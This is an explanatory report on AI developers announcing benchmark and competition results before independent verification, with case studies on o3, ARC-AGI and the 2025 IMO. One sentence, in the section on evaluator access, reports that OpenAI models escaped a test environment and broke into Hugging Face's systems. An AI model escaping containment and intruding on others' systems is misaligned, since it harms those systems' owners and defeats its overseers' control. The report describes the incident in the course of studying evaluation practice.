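# How AI developers announce capabilities before anyone independent has checked them

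## What an unverified capability claim is and who can check it

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do, or has done, a particular thing, such as answering science questions at a certain level, repairing faulty software or proving a theorem. Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, regularly make these claims, usually on the day they release a model and sometimes well before. Often the developer ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company has yet had a chance to repeat it. The claim is then unverified, though it may well be true.

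Much of the vocabulary for discussing unverified capability claims comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can assess against evidence.

### What a score belongs to

Many capability claims are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, for which the model writes code and automatic tests check whether it works.

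That number depends on the version of the model, the test setup and the set of questions, so it isn't a property of the model alone. The test setup includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It also includes the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out the model's commands, which is called a harness or scaffold.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports that switching the harness alone changes the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, under six different resource allowances,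 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous allowance than under the strictest. Some of that came from fewer crashes. But beyond about three times the recommended resources, successes rose faster than crashes fell, because the model could install large software packages and try methods that need more resources, which in effect made the test easier. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points unless the configurations are known and matched.

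Scores on plain question-and-answer tests vary less. When Epoch AI changed the prompt and the randomness setting for one OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has 198 questions, too few to distinguish that spread from chance.

The question set can also vary. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with the testing infrastructure. A model that solved 191 of those 477 would score 40%, or 38% if the missing 23 were counted as failures.

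### What an announcement has to state

Suppose a developer announces: "Our new model solves 40% of benchmark X." To check that, a reader needs the following.

| Item | Enough to check | Not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The exact version under test, and whether it is the one on sale | "Our new model" |
| Question set | The benchmark's release number, and a count of the questions or the words "full set" | The benchmark's name |
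| Harness | An identifier for the exact software environment | A description in prose |
| Attempts per question | The number of attempts, and how they combine into one mark | "Standard settings" |
| Computing budget | Tokens (the units of text a model processes), dollars at a stated rate, or running time | "High compute" |
| Grader | Who or what marked the answers; for an AI grader, its version and instructions | "Graded automatically" |
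| Access | Who else can use this version, by what route and from what date | "Available soon" |

The thresholds for question set, harness and budget follow the strict scoring rules in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), under which the sentence "We evaluate on SWE-bench Verified" earns only partial credit unless it includes a release identifier. The thresholds for model version and grader follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Its template also calls for the number of full runs and a margin of uncertainty. If benchmark X has 200 questions, the 40% score has a margin of about 7 points either way from chance alone.

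Leaving out the number of attempts can greatly change what a figure means. If a model has a 12% chance of solving any given question on one try, and a question counts as solved when any of four independent tries succeeds, the model's expected score is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%. That may be a reasonable measure where wrong answers are easy to detect and discard, as with code that has to pass a test, but 12% is the relevant number for a user who gets one answer and cannot tell whether it is right.

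The grader needs checking too. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, tells evaluators to compare automatic marks with human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns of contamination, where a system that has trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than it would on unseen questions. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk.

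Elicitation is the effort made to draw out a model's best performance. Disputes between developers and outsiders are often about elicitation, because a low score from an outsider can mean that the developer exaggerated or that the outsider handled the model badly. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. But a developer that tunes its harness to a particular test may get a score that no customer will see. Which setup is fair depends on the purpose of the test, so *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to state what they are testing for and in what context of use.

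When the test settings are missing, nobody can settle a dispute over a score. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not determine which ones.

Published results usually omit some of the settings needed to rerun a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic fact that an outsider would need to run the test again. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries supplied 16.6% of these facts on average and the developers' entries supplied none. Some of these gaps may come from how the results were collected,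 since the collection draws on leaderboards and conversion tools and could miss a setting that a developer published elsewhere. Still, NIST, the American standards agency, also described consistent practice as "only beginning to emerge" in its early 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### The kinds of checking

A self-reported result is one that the developer of the system measured and published. The developer knows the model best and has the fullest access to it, but also has the most to gain from a high score. On simple tests, self-reported scores have roughly matched independent measurements. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own. (Mistral had published none, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed.) The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was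 statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could only have detected exaggerations of roughly four to six points or more. The choice of harness also has little effect on multiple-choice scores, whereas it can change coding scores.

In the wider collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported on the same measure in 181 groups of results, and 94 of those groups showed disagreements above a 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for chance variation, so not every disagreement reflects a difference in method, let alone a false claim.

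A developer can also commission a review, in which outside experts it has chosen check the claim. Mathematicians might read a proof, for example, or a testing organisation might try the model before release. Competent reviewers can establish whether the material they are shown is sound, but they cannot assess what they never see, such as failed runs or problems on which the model made no progress. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that developers sometimes used evaluators without naming them and often left out details of the method.

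The organisation that owns a benchmark can run the test itself. It can keep the questions private and put every model through the same harness, which makes its figures especially useful for comparing models. NIST has launched a programme of this kind, which tests models on data that is new to them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An owner's run is weaker evidence of the best a model can do, because a standard harness may not suit every model. Keeping questions private also has limits, because each run sends them to whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI notes that evaluators may avoid the developer's own servers for that reason.

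Replication means that outsiders obtain the same result again, from the system or from the published method. It requires less trust in any single party than the other checks on a benchmark score, but it has to wait until outsiders can use the model, and the first weeks are a poor time to try. Epoch AI found that companies hosting other developers' models served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one, with cut-off answers and errors that lowered its scores. A successful replication also doesn't show that the test was good, because repeating a flawed test reproduces the flaw. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats confirming a developer's evaluation and adding independent methods as separate uses of outside assessment.

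Mathematical claims can be checked more rigorously. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem as stated in Lean is correct, regardless of who wrote or paid for the proof. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that formal proof gives certainty "subject to certain assumptions". For a capability claim, the important assumption is that the formal statement matches the intended problem, which a mathematician can usually check far faster than the proof itself. A Lean file doesn't show how much people helped the AI system or whether the result was already in the literature, so it cannot settle priority, the recognition for reaching a result first.

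### Degrees of independence

An independent evaluation is run or graded by people the developer neither employs nor directs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also requires that evaluators be free to choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers. It further requires that they be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Few arrangements meet all these conditions, so it makes more sense to ask how independent a check was, and in what respect.

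Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a developer can create a conflict of interest by commissioning and paying an evaluator, and that a developer that merely agrees to be tested still controls the terms. An evaluator can also depend, less obviously, on free use of models or computers, which the supplier can withdraw. For example, Epoch AI ran its comparison of hosting companies on credits from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many of them. Epoch disclosed this and kept full editorial control, which makes it a very mild case.

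Evaluators' access to models varies just as much. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Even evaluators working on site may not get enough. In the summer of 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

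A developer that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also propose grading audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The right to publish may matter most to the public, because even honest testing will mislead if only favourable findings come out. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators show the developer a report before publication and let it remove only sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and disclose whether any removal affects the conclusions. Practice does not yet follow these recommendations, and Kalkar and colleagues describe tensions over publication that already threaten the independence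 of the new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Announcing before the check is done

A developer can publish a result without mentioning that no one outside the company has checked it. If the result is a score of 40%, for example, it then goes into a chart beside other companies' scores, and readers will probably assume that somebody measured them all in the same way.

A developer can instead attach a provisional label, such as "preview", "likely correct" or "precautionary", to mark a claim or a model as not yet settled. Adding a label takes little effort, and its value depends on how specific it is. "Preview" might mean that the model is unfinished or that its testing is incomplete. A label that names the missing check and who will carry it out gives readers a specific commitment to hold the developer to.

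The developer can also stage the disclosure, releasing the claim, its evidence and access to the system at different times or to different groups. A score might come out one month, the method the next and the model the month after, with selected testers getting the model early. Staging can include an embargo, an agreement or request not to publish before a set date. An embargo may give reviewers time to finish before the claim goes out, but competition to win customers and to be first pushes developers to announce sooner. Staging also makes the model version harder to identify, since the system outsiders receive may differ from the one that produced the original score. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators reassess a finding whenever a developer deploys an updated version. By the same logic, a good result from the model on sale does not confirm an earlier version's score.

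## OpenAI's o3 model and the FrontierMath score

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in a livestream on 20 December 2024. It released the model on 16 April 2025, so for almost four months the public could not rerun the tests behind the impressive results OpenAI had reported.

One figure was o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had introduced that November. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the questions, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told viewers that every model then available scored below 2%. He said OpenAI was getting over 25% internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

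Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Chen's wording did qualify the result, since anyone who knew the term could gather that the test was in-house and that OpenAI had let the model use a lot of computing. But he did not give the amount, the number of attempts per problem or the set of problems, nor did he indicate that the rivals' 2% came from equally generous settings. OpenAI's chart simply put 25.2% for o3 beside 2.0% for the best earlier model.

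### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

That same day, it emerged that OpenAI had helped pay for FrontierMath. Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark for the fifth time and added a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, the core of the benchmark. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else, and it needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission to disclose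 before it announced the benchmark in November, but got it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Until then, readers of the FrontierMath paper had no way to know that OpenAI, whose models the paper ranked, had funded the benchmark.

Many of the mathematicians did not know either, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the organization should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

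The main worry was contamination. Even without training a model on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to choose training methods and settings that raised the score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own tests of the model on the holdout problems.

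### Epoch's own measurement

Epoch published its result on 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release. The released model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did better, at 15% to 19%, and that the older o3-mini also scored slightly higher than o3.

The scores for o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI had announced that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, using high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code, but Epoch measured 11%.

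These low scores are some evidence that neither model had memorised the answers, since a model that had should have done well whoever ran the test. The scores don't rule out that OpenAI trained the unreleased December version differently, or that OpenAI's access to the problems helped it choose settings.

Chance does not explain the gap for o3. A score *p* on *n* problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). OpenAI's December figure came from a version of FrontierMath with about 180 problems. Epoch used the 290 private problems of the February 2025 version, a count that appears in the copy of Epoch's documentation held by Our World in Data. The standard errors are then:

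- for OpenAI, √(0.252 × 0.748 / 180), or about 3.2 percentage points;
- for Epoch, √(0.10 × 0.90 / 290), or about 1.8 points.

The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points, so a 15-point gap is about four standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size of OpenAI's set, since the gap would still be about three standard errors with only 90 problems.

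### Why the two scores differed

The calculations above rule out luck in how the model performed, but the December problems may still have been easier. Suppose that all 180 of them stayed in the later version, and that they included all 29 problems o3 solved there (10% of 290). Suppose too that o3 would have solved all ten public problems Epoch left out, which were also among the 180. It would then have solved 39 of the 180, or 22%. Even this extreme split falls slightly short of OpenAI's figure, and a realistic one would fall well short.

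The released o3 was not the same as the December version. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, so its results might differ. Such changes can lower a score on very hard mathematics, where long, compute-intensive reasoning helps.

OpenAI's own December results are the best evidence of how much the computing budget mattered. They included a lower score alongside the headline one, and BusinessGhana noted that the lower score roughly matched what Epoch later found. So the preview version of o3, in a less demanding configuration, apparently scored about the same as the released model did in Epoch's test. Most of the gap was therefore already present in OpenAI's chart. The simplest reading is that the headline score depended on the extra computing, though the effects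 of a weaker model and a better test setup may have happened to cancel out.

The test setup matters more for o3-mini, because OpenAI reported that score for a model it was releasing. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay by someone who tried o3-mini on the problems in the ordinary chat interface, suggests that OpenAI got more out of the model through longer reasoning, tools and, in some experiments, several attempts. Several attempts can't account for the 32%, which OpenAI described as a first-attempt score. Python is a doubtful explanation too, since Epoch's harness also lets models run it. In the version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run code until it has used 660,000 tokens, then must submit an answer before a hard limit of a million. The remaining possible explanations are reasoning time, prompting, other details of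 OpenAI's harness and any difference in the problems. Without OpenAI's settings, outsiders could not tell how much each contributed to the gap.

OpenAI probably did measure the 25%, but on a system that no customer ever received, in a configuration that few would have paid for. Crouse advised readers to dig into the version numbers, which was sensible in April, but Chen's claim had not included one.

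### The same preview on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI showed a second set of o3 results in the December livestream, from tests run by ARC Prize, an outside nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. ARC Prize tested the preview version of o3 on 100 tasks that it does not publish, and presented the scores on the livestream.

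ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave far more detail about o3's ARC-AGI results than OpenAI had given about the FrontierMath score. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model in two configurations. One took 6 samples (separate attempts) per task, and the other took 1,024 and used about 172 times as much computing. The report listed tokens and costs, and noted that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much it had helped.

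When OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize tested it again and published the results in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | About $26 a task |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | About $4,560 a task |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 7 of 100 tasks produced no answer and counted as wrong |
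| Released o3, high effort | No official score | Only 37 of 100 tasks produced an answer |

At medium effort, the released model would have scored only 60% even if it had solved all seven missing tasks. At high effort, it solved 82% of the 37 tasks it answered, but ARC Prize declined to rank that score. The tasks it answered first tended to be the easier ones, so the score would have overstated its performance.

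OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two models were different. The released o3 could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and for use in products. It had less compute available at test time. OpenAI also had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI data, though it had probably been exposed to the public tasks indirectly. Because the models differed in all these ways at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference. It does show that together they could lower a score by more than 20 points when the same organisation ran the same benchmark both times.

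The o3 case also shows a limit of checking before release. ARC Prize's December scores were independent and correct, but a buyer in April could learn little from them about the released o3, which was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize added a notice saying so to the top of its December report on the day OpenAI released o3.

ARC Prize also had to revise its cost estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the preview. It first estimated that the expensive configuration cost about $3,000 a task. In the spring of 2025 it raised the estimate to as much as $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The current figure of $4,560 dates from December 2025 and is based on the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI product.

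### How ARC Prize verifies a score now

In November 2025 ARC Prize formalised its practice as ARC Prize Verified, a programme that certifies scores on its hidden tasks. Five AI developers became sponsors at the same time, so the programme's rules have to address the kind of conflict of interest that had embarrassed Epoch.

Under the policy, ARC Prize discloses all its donors and gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks and no say over methods or timing. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a developer take no part in decisions about its models. A panel of three academics reviews the methodology but not individual results. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the hidden tasks that reach their servers during a test. It calls these tasks "semi-private", acknowledging that some may leak over time. It also compares each model's results on public and hidden tasks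 to look for signs of leakage.

When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, the score must be published within 30 days of the model's release, and a sponsor cannot impose a longer embargo. This prevents a developer from hiding a bad result, but the o3 case could still happen again because the policy doesn't promise a retest when the released model differs from the one tested.

The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, which would exclude the 1,024-sample test of the o3 preview. ARC Prize has not kept strictly to the cap, since every run it lists for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost more than $17,000. It does warn in the policy that earlier verified results may not meet the current criteria.

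### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. A game can last for hundreds of moves, so what the harness lets the model remember greatly affects its performance.

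OpenAI made this case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). ARC Prize's standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had to figure out each game afresh on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record when it grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI pointed out that its own products work this way.

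According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard approach, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons between models would be fair. OpenAI wanted to show how its model performs with the memory features that customers get, while ARC Prize wanted to compare models under the same restrictions.

By September ARC Prize had decided to report scores on both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the developer's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores across six reasoning effort settings, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The amount of reasoning therefore mattered much more on the standard harness.

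OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher number. It opened by announcing that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and did not mention the harness there. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an embargoed draft sent to journalists had given 98.6%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort, and 99.9% is the score at "high", a lower setting. The revision therefore looks like a switch to the best of the six settings, which would fit the post's disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

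The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter lets the model keep its own earlier thinking but supplies no answers or code tools. The fair complaint is that OpenAI led with one number when ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark and ran both tests, had published two.

The gap remained in November. ARC Prize confirmed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup, the first model to do so. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists the model's score as 100.00%.

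Users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra was worse in practice than early reviews had suggested. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that an OpenAI employee attributed part of the difference to early testers having had a version from before some last-minute changes. That is no reason to doubt ARC Prize's score, but it is the same kind of mismatch as the one between the o3 preview and the released o3.

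### FrontierMath since the dispute

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI knew in 2025 how many of the FrontierMath problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released a corrected version on 12 June, having fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Models' scores rose significantly as a result, according to Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

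The old scores for o3 came from a flawed test. If the listed answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, so both the 25% and the 10% may have understated what o3 could do. Faulty problems could create a gap between the two scores on their own only if they were much more common in one set than in the other.

The revised benchmark has 338 problems, including 43 research-level problems in Tier 4. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark, and Epoch AI now states this on the benchmark's page. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which it rounded to 98% in its launch post.

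Two of the 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 for testing, so a score of 97.6% means 40 were solved. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. Forlini found that OpenAI had changed the Tier 4 score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34) within about a day of the launch. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common before a launch, and that companies should state what they changed about a test whenever they revise a score.

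## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with full written proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. In July 2025, 641 students from 112 countries competed on Australia's Sunshine Coast, according to SpaceDaily. A gold medal required 35 points.

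OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental language model had scored 35 on the same problems. Both models solved the first five and failed on the sixth. The companies said the models worked within the students' time limits and without the internet or software tools. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July. Different people marked the two companies' proofs, and the timing of OpenAI's announcement started a dispute over whether it had ignored an embargo.

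### Official marking and invited experts

The IMO calls its markers coordinators. They work from a marking scheme set before the exam and discuss each script with the leader of the student's team, according to *IMO 2024 and 2025* by Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 who blogs as vEnhance (2025). *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that the scheme is confidential and that coordinators consult one another to keep marks consistent.

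DeepMind submitted its proofs to IMO coordinators. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, then confirmed that they had earned 35 points, in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). He said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its proofs. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result on X, said they had graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. He did not name them. Thang Luong of DeepMind objected that nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a gold medal because it had not used the official marking guidelines (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*).

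Luong had a point, because 35 was the exact threshold for gold, and losing a single point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. But a marking scheme mostly determines partial credit for incomplete solutions, and a complete, correct proof earns 7 points with or without one. OpenAI published its proofs on the day of the announcement, so anyone with the skill could check them for gaps.

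OpenAI's proofs were hard to read because the model wrote in clipped, half-grammatical sentences, and one mathematically minded reader complained that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, someone who had read both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 found OpenAI's proof for problem 4 roundabout, but still thought all the answers would most likely get full marks. These were informal checks of only some of the proofs. However, rivals had good reason to look for an error in the rest, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that someone would have found one if it existed, so OpenAI's score of 35 is probably correct.

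DeepMind's grade was also criticized. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described the result as "officially graded and certified". A volunteer who had helped with problem setting and grading, sragavan99 (2025), wrote in *IMO 2025* that any claim of official grading was a misrepresentation "at best", because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as going through channels that the leaders of the marking have endorsed. Both this volunteer and the anonymous coordinator describe company employees carrying laptops around after the closing ceremony and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot, though neither names the company. Dolinar's public confirmation gives DeepMind's grade more authority than such an informal check, but it does not show how closely the marking followed the full procedure.

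### What the marking could not establish

In a statement for the closing day, Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind AI results, including the computing used, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce them. The statement mentions a presentation due "later this morning", and OpenAI did not announce its result until about 6 p.m. local time. Dolinar was therefore very unlikely to have been responding to OpenAI, although *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), in the Australian newsletter The Sizzle, treated the statement as a response. He was discussing the companies that had tested their models in cooperation with the IMO, so his caution applies to DeepMind's result as well.

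The mathematician Terence Tao explained why the methods matter by imagining changes to the students' exam. A team leader might give the students days instead of hours, reword the questions, let all six students work together or hint at promising approaches. The leader might also hand in only the best of several attempts, or quietly withdraw the team if none succeeded. The students would still have produced every proof, but their chances of success would be much better than under the normal rules.

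Companies can also submit only the best of a model's attempts, a practice called "best-of-n" that Scientific American discusses in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. A published proof doesn't show how many other attempts the company discarded. In June 2025, Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator, had proposed a remedy in an online discussion begun by Jiang (2025), *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*. He wrote that if a model made several attempts, the model itself should choose which to submit, and the coordinators who had marked the students' work on that problem should mark the model's submission.

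DeepMind disclosed some of the help its model received. The model could pursue several lines of reasoning at once, and DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching IMO questions. OpenAI said that its model thought for hours and that it had done very little work specific to the IMO, but it did not publish its prompts or how much computing power it used. Prompts can make a real difference. Outside researchers got the already public Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems with prompts that included suggestions such as using induction on problem 1.

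OpenAI's more important claim was that general-purpose techniques, rather than training for one competition, had produced the result. Correct proofs are weak evidence for that claim, and outsiders could not try the model on anything else. Wei called the model "an experimental research model" and warned that OpenAI would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. This was more informative than the label OpenAI had given the o3 score, because it made clear that the model would not be available soon. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose method the developer had not disclosed beforehand, adding that he did not mean any single result.

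Even a fully verified score of 35 would have been modest evidence of progress. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

### What the organisers asked, and of whom

Three weeks before the closing ceremony, Myers warned that companies in a hurry might announce results while many of the people qualified to comment were still busy at the IMO or travelling home. The IMO invited some AI companies, which privately tested their models on the problems, to an event alongside the competition. The organisers asked for a delay before any announcement, but the people involved gave different accounts of the request.

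| Who gave the account | Part in the 2025 IMO | What the account says about waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics | Cooperated with the IMO | The IMO Board asked participating companies to hold their results until 28 July |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Cooperated with the IMO | The Board asked "all AI labs" to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim |
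| Joseph Myers | Coordinator | Coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony |
| Noam Brown, OpenAI | Did not cooperate with the IMO | A board member asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and nobody asked for longer |

Monday 28 July was nine days after the ceremony, so Harmonic's date fits Myers's account. Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risks, said that the cooperating companies had agreed to the date in meetings with IMO representatives on 16 July. OpenAI was apparently not at those meetings, so Brown could be right that nobody gave OpenAI the later date.

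Brown's account is harder to reconcile with that of Hassabis, who said the Board had made its request to every AI lab. The request may never have reached OpenAI in full, or Hassabis may have meant only the labs that took part. Samin quoted an unnamed person involved who thought OpenAI might well have been unaware of the ground rules. This supports Brown's account, especially since the person was otherwise critical of OpenAI's choices.

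There are also two accounts of why OpenAI was not part of the arrangement, and both may be true. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison reports that Brown said the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody ever offered it a version in ordinary language. Samin's source expected that OpenAI could have joined the meetings if it had asked the IMO.

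The best-known criticism of OpenAI came from Myers, who had discussed the announcement with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, at the closing party. With her approval, he reported a general sense among the jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" for developers to announce so close to the event. He said he was not speaking for the IMO or its Board, and he had not had a chance to ask Dolinar.

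Brown's reply is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI knowingly broke an embargo, but a weaker one to the complaint about courtesy. According to sragavan99, one company announced within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and news coverage then concentrated on AI. OpenAI's post also came before the closing party. OpenAI could have asked the organisers what they were requesting of everyone else, and waiting a week would not have harmed the students. OpenAI's replies therefore don't resolve the complaint about courtesy, though the published proofs largely answer the one about the grade.

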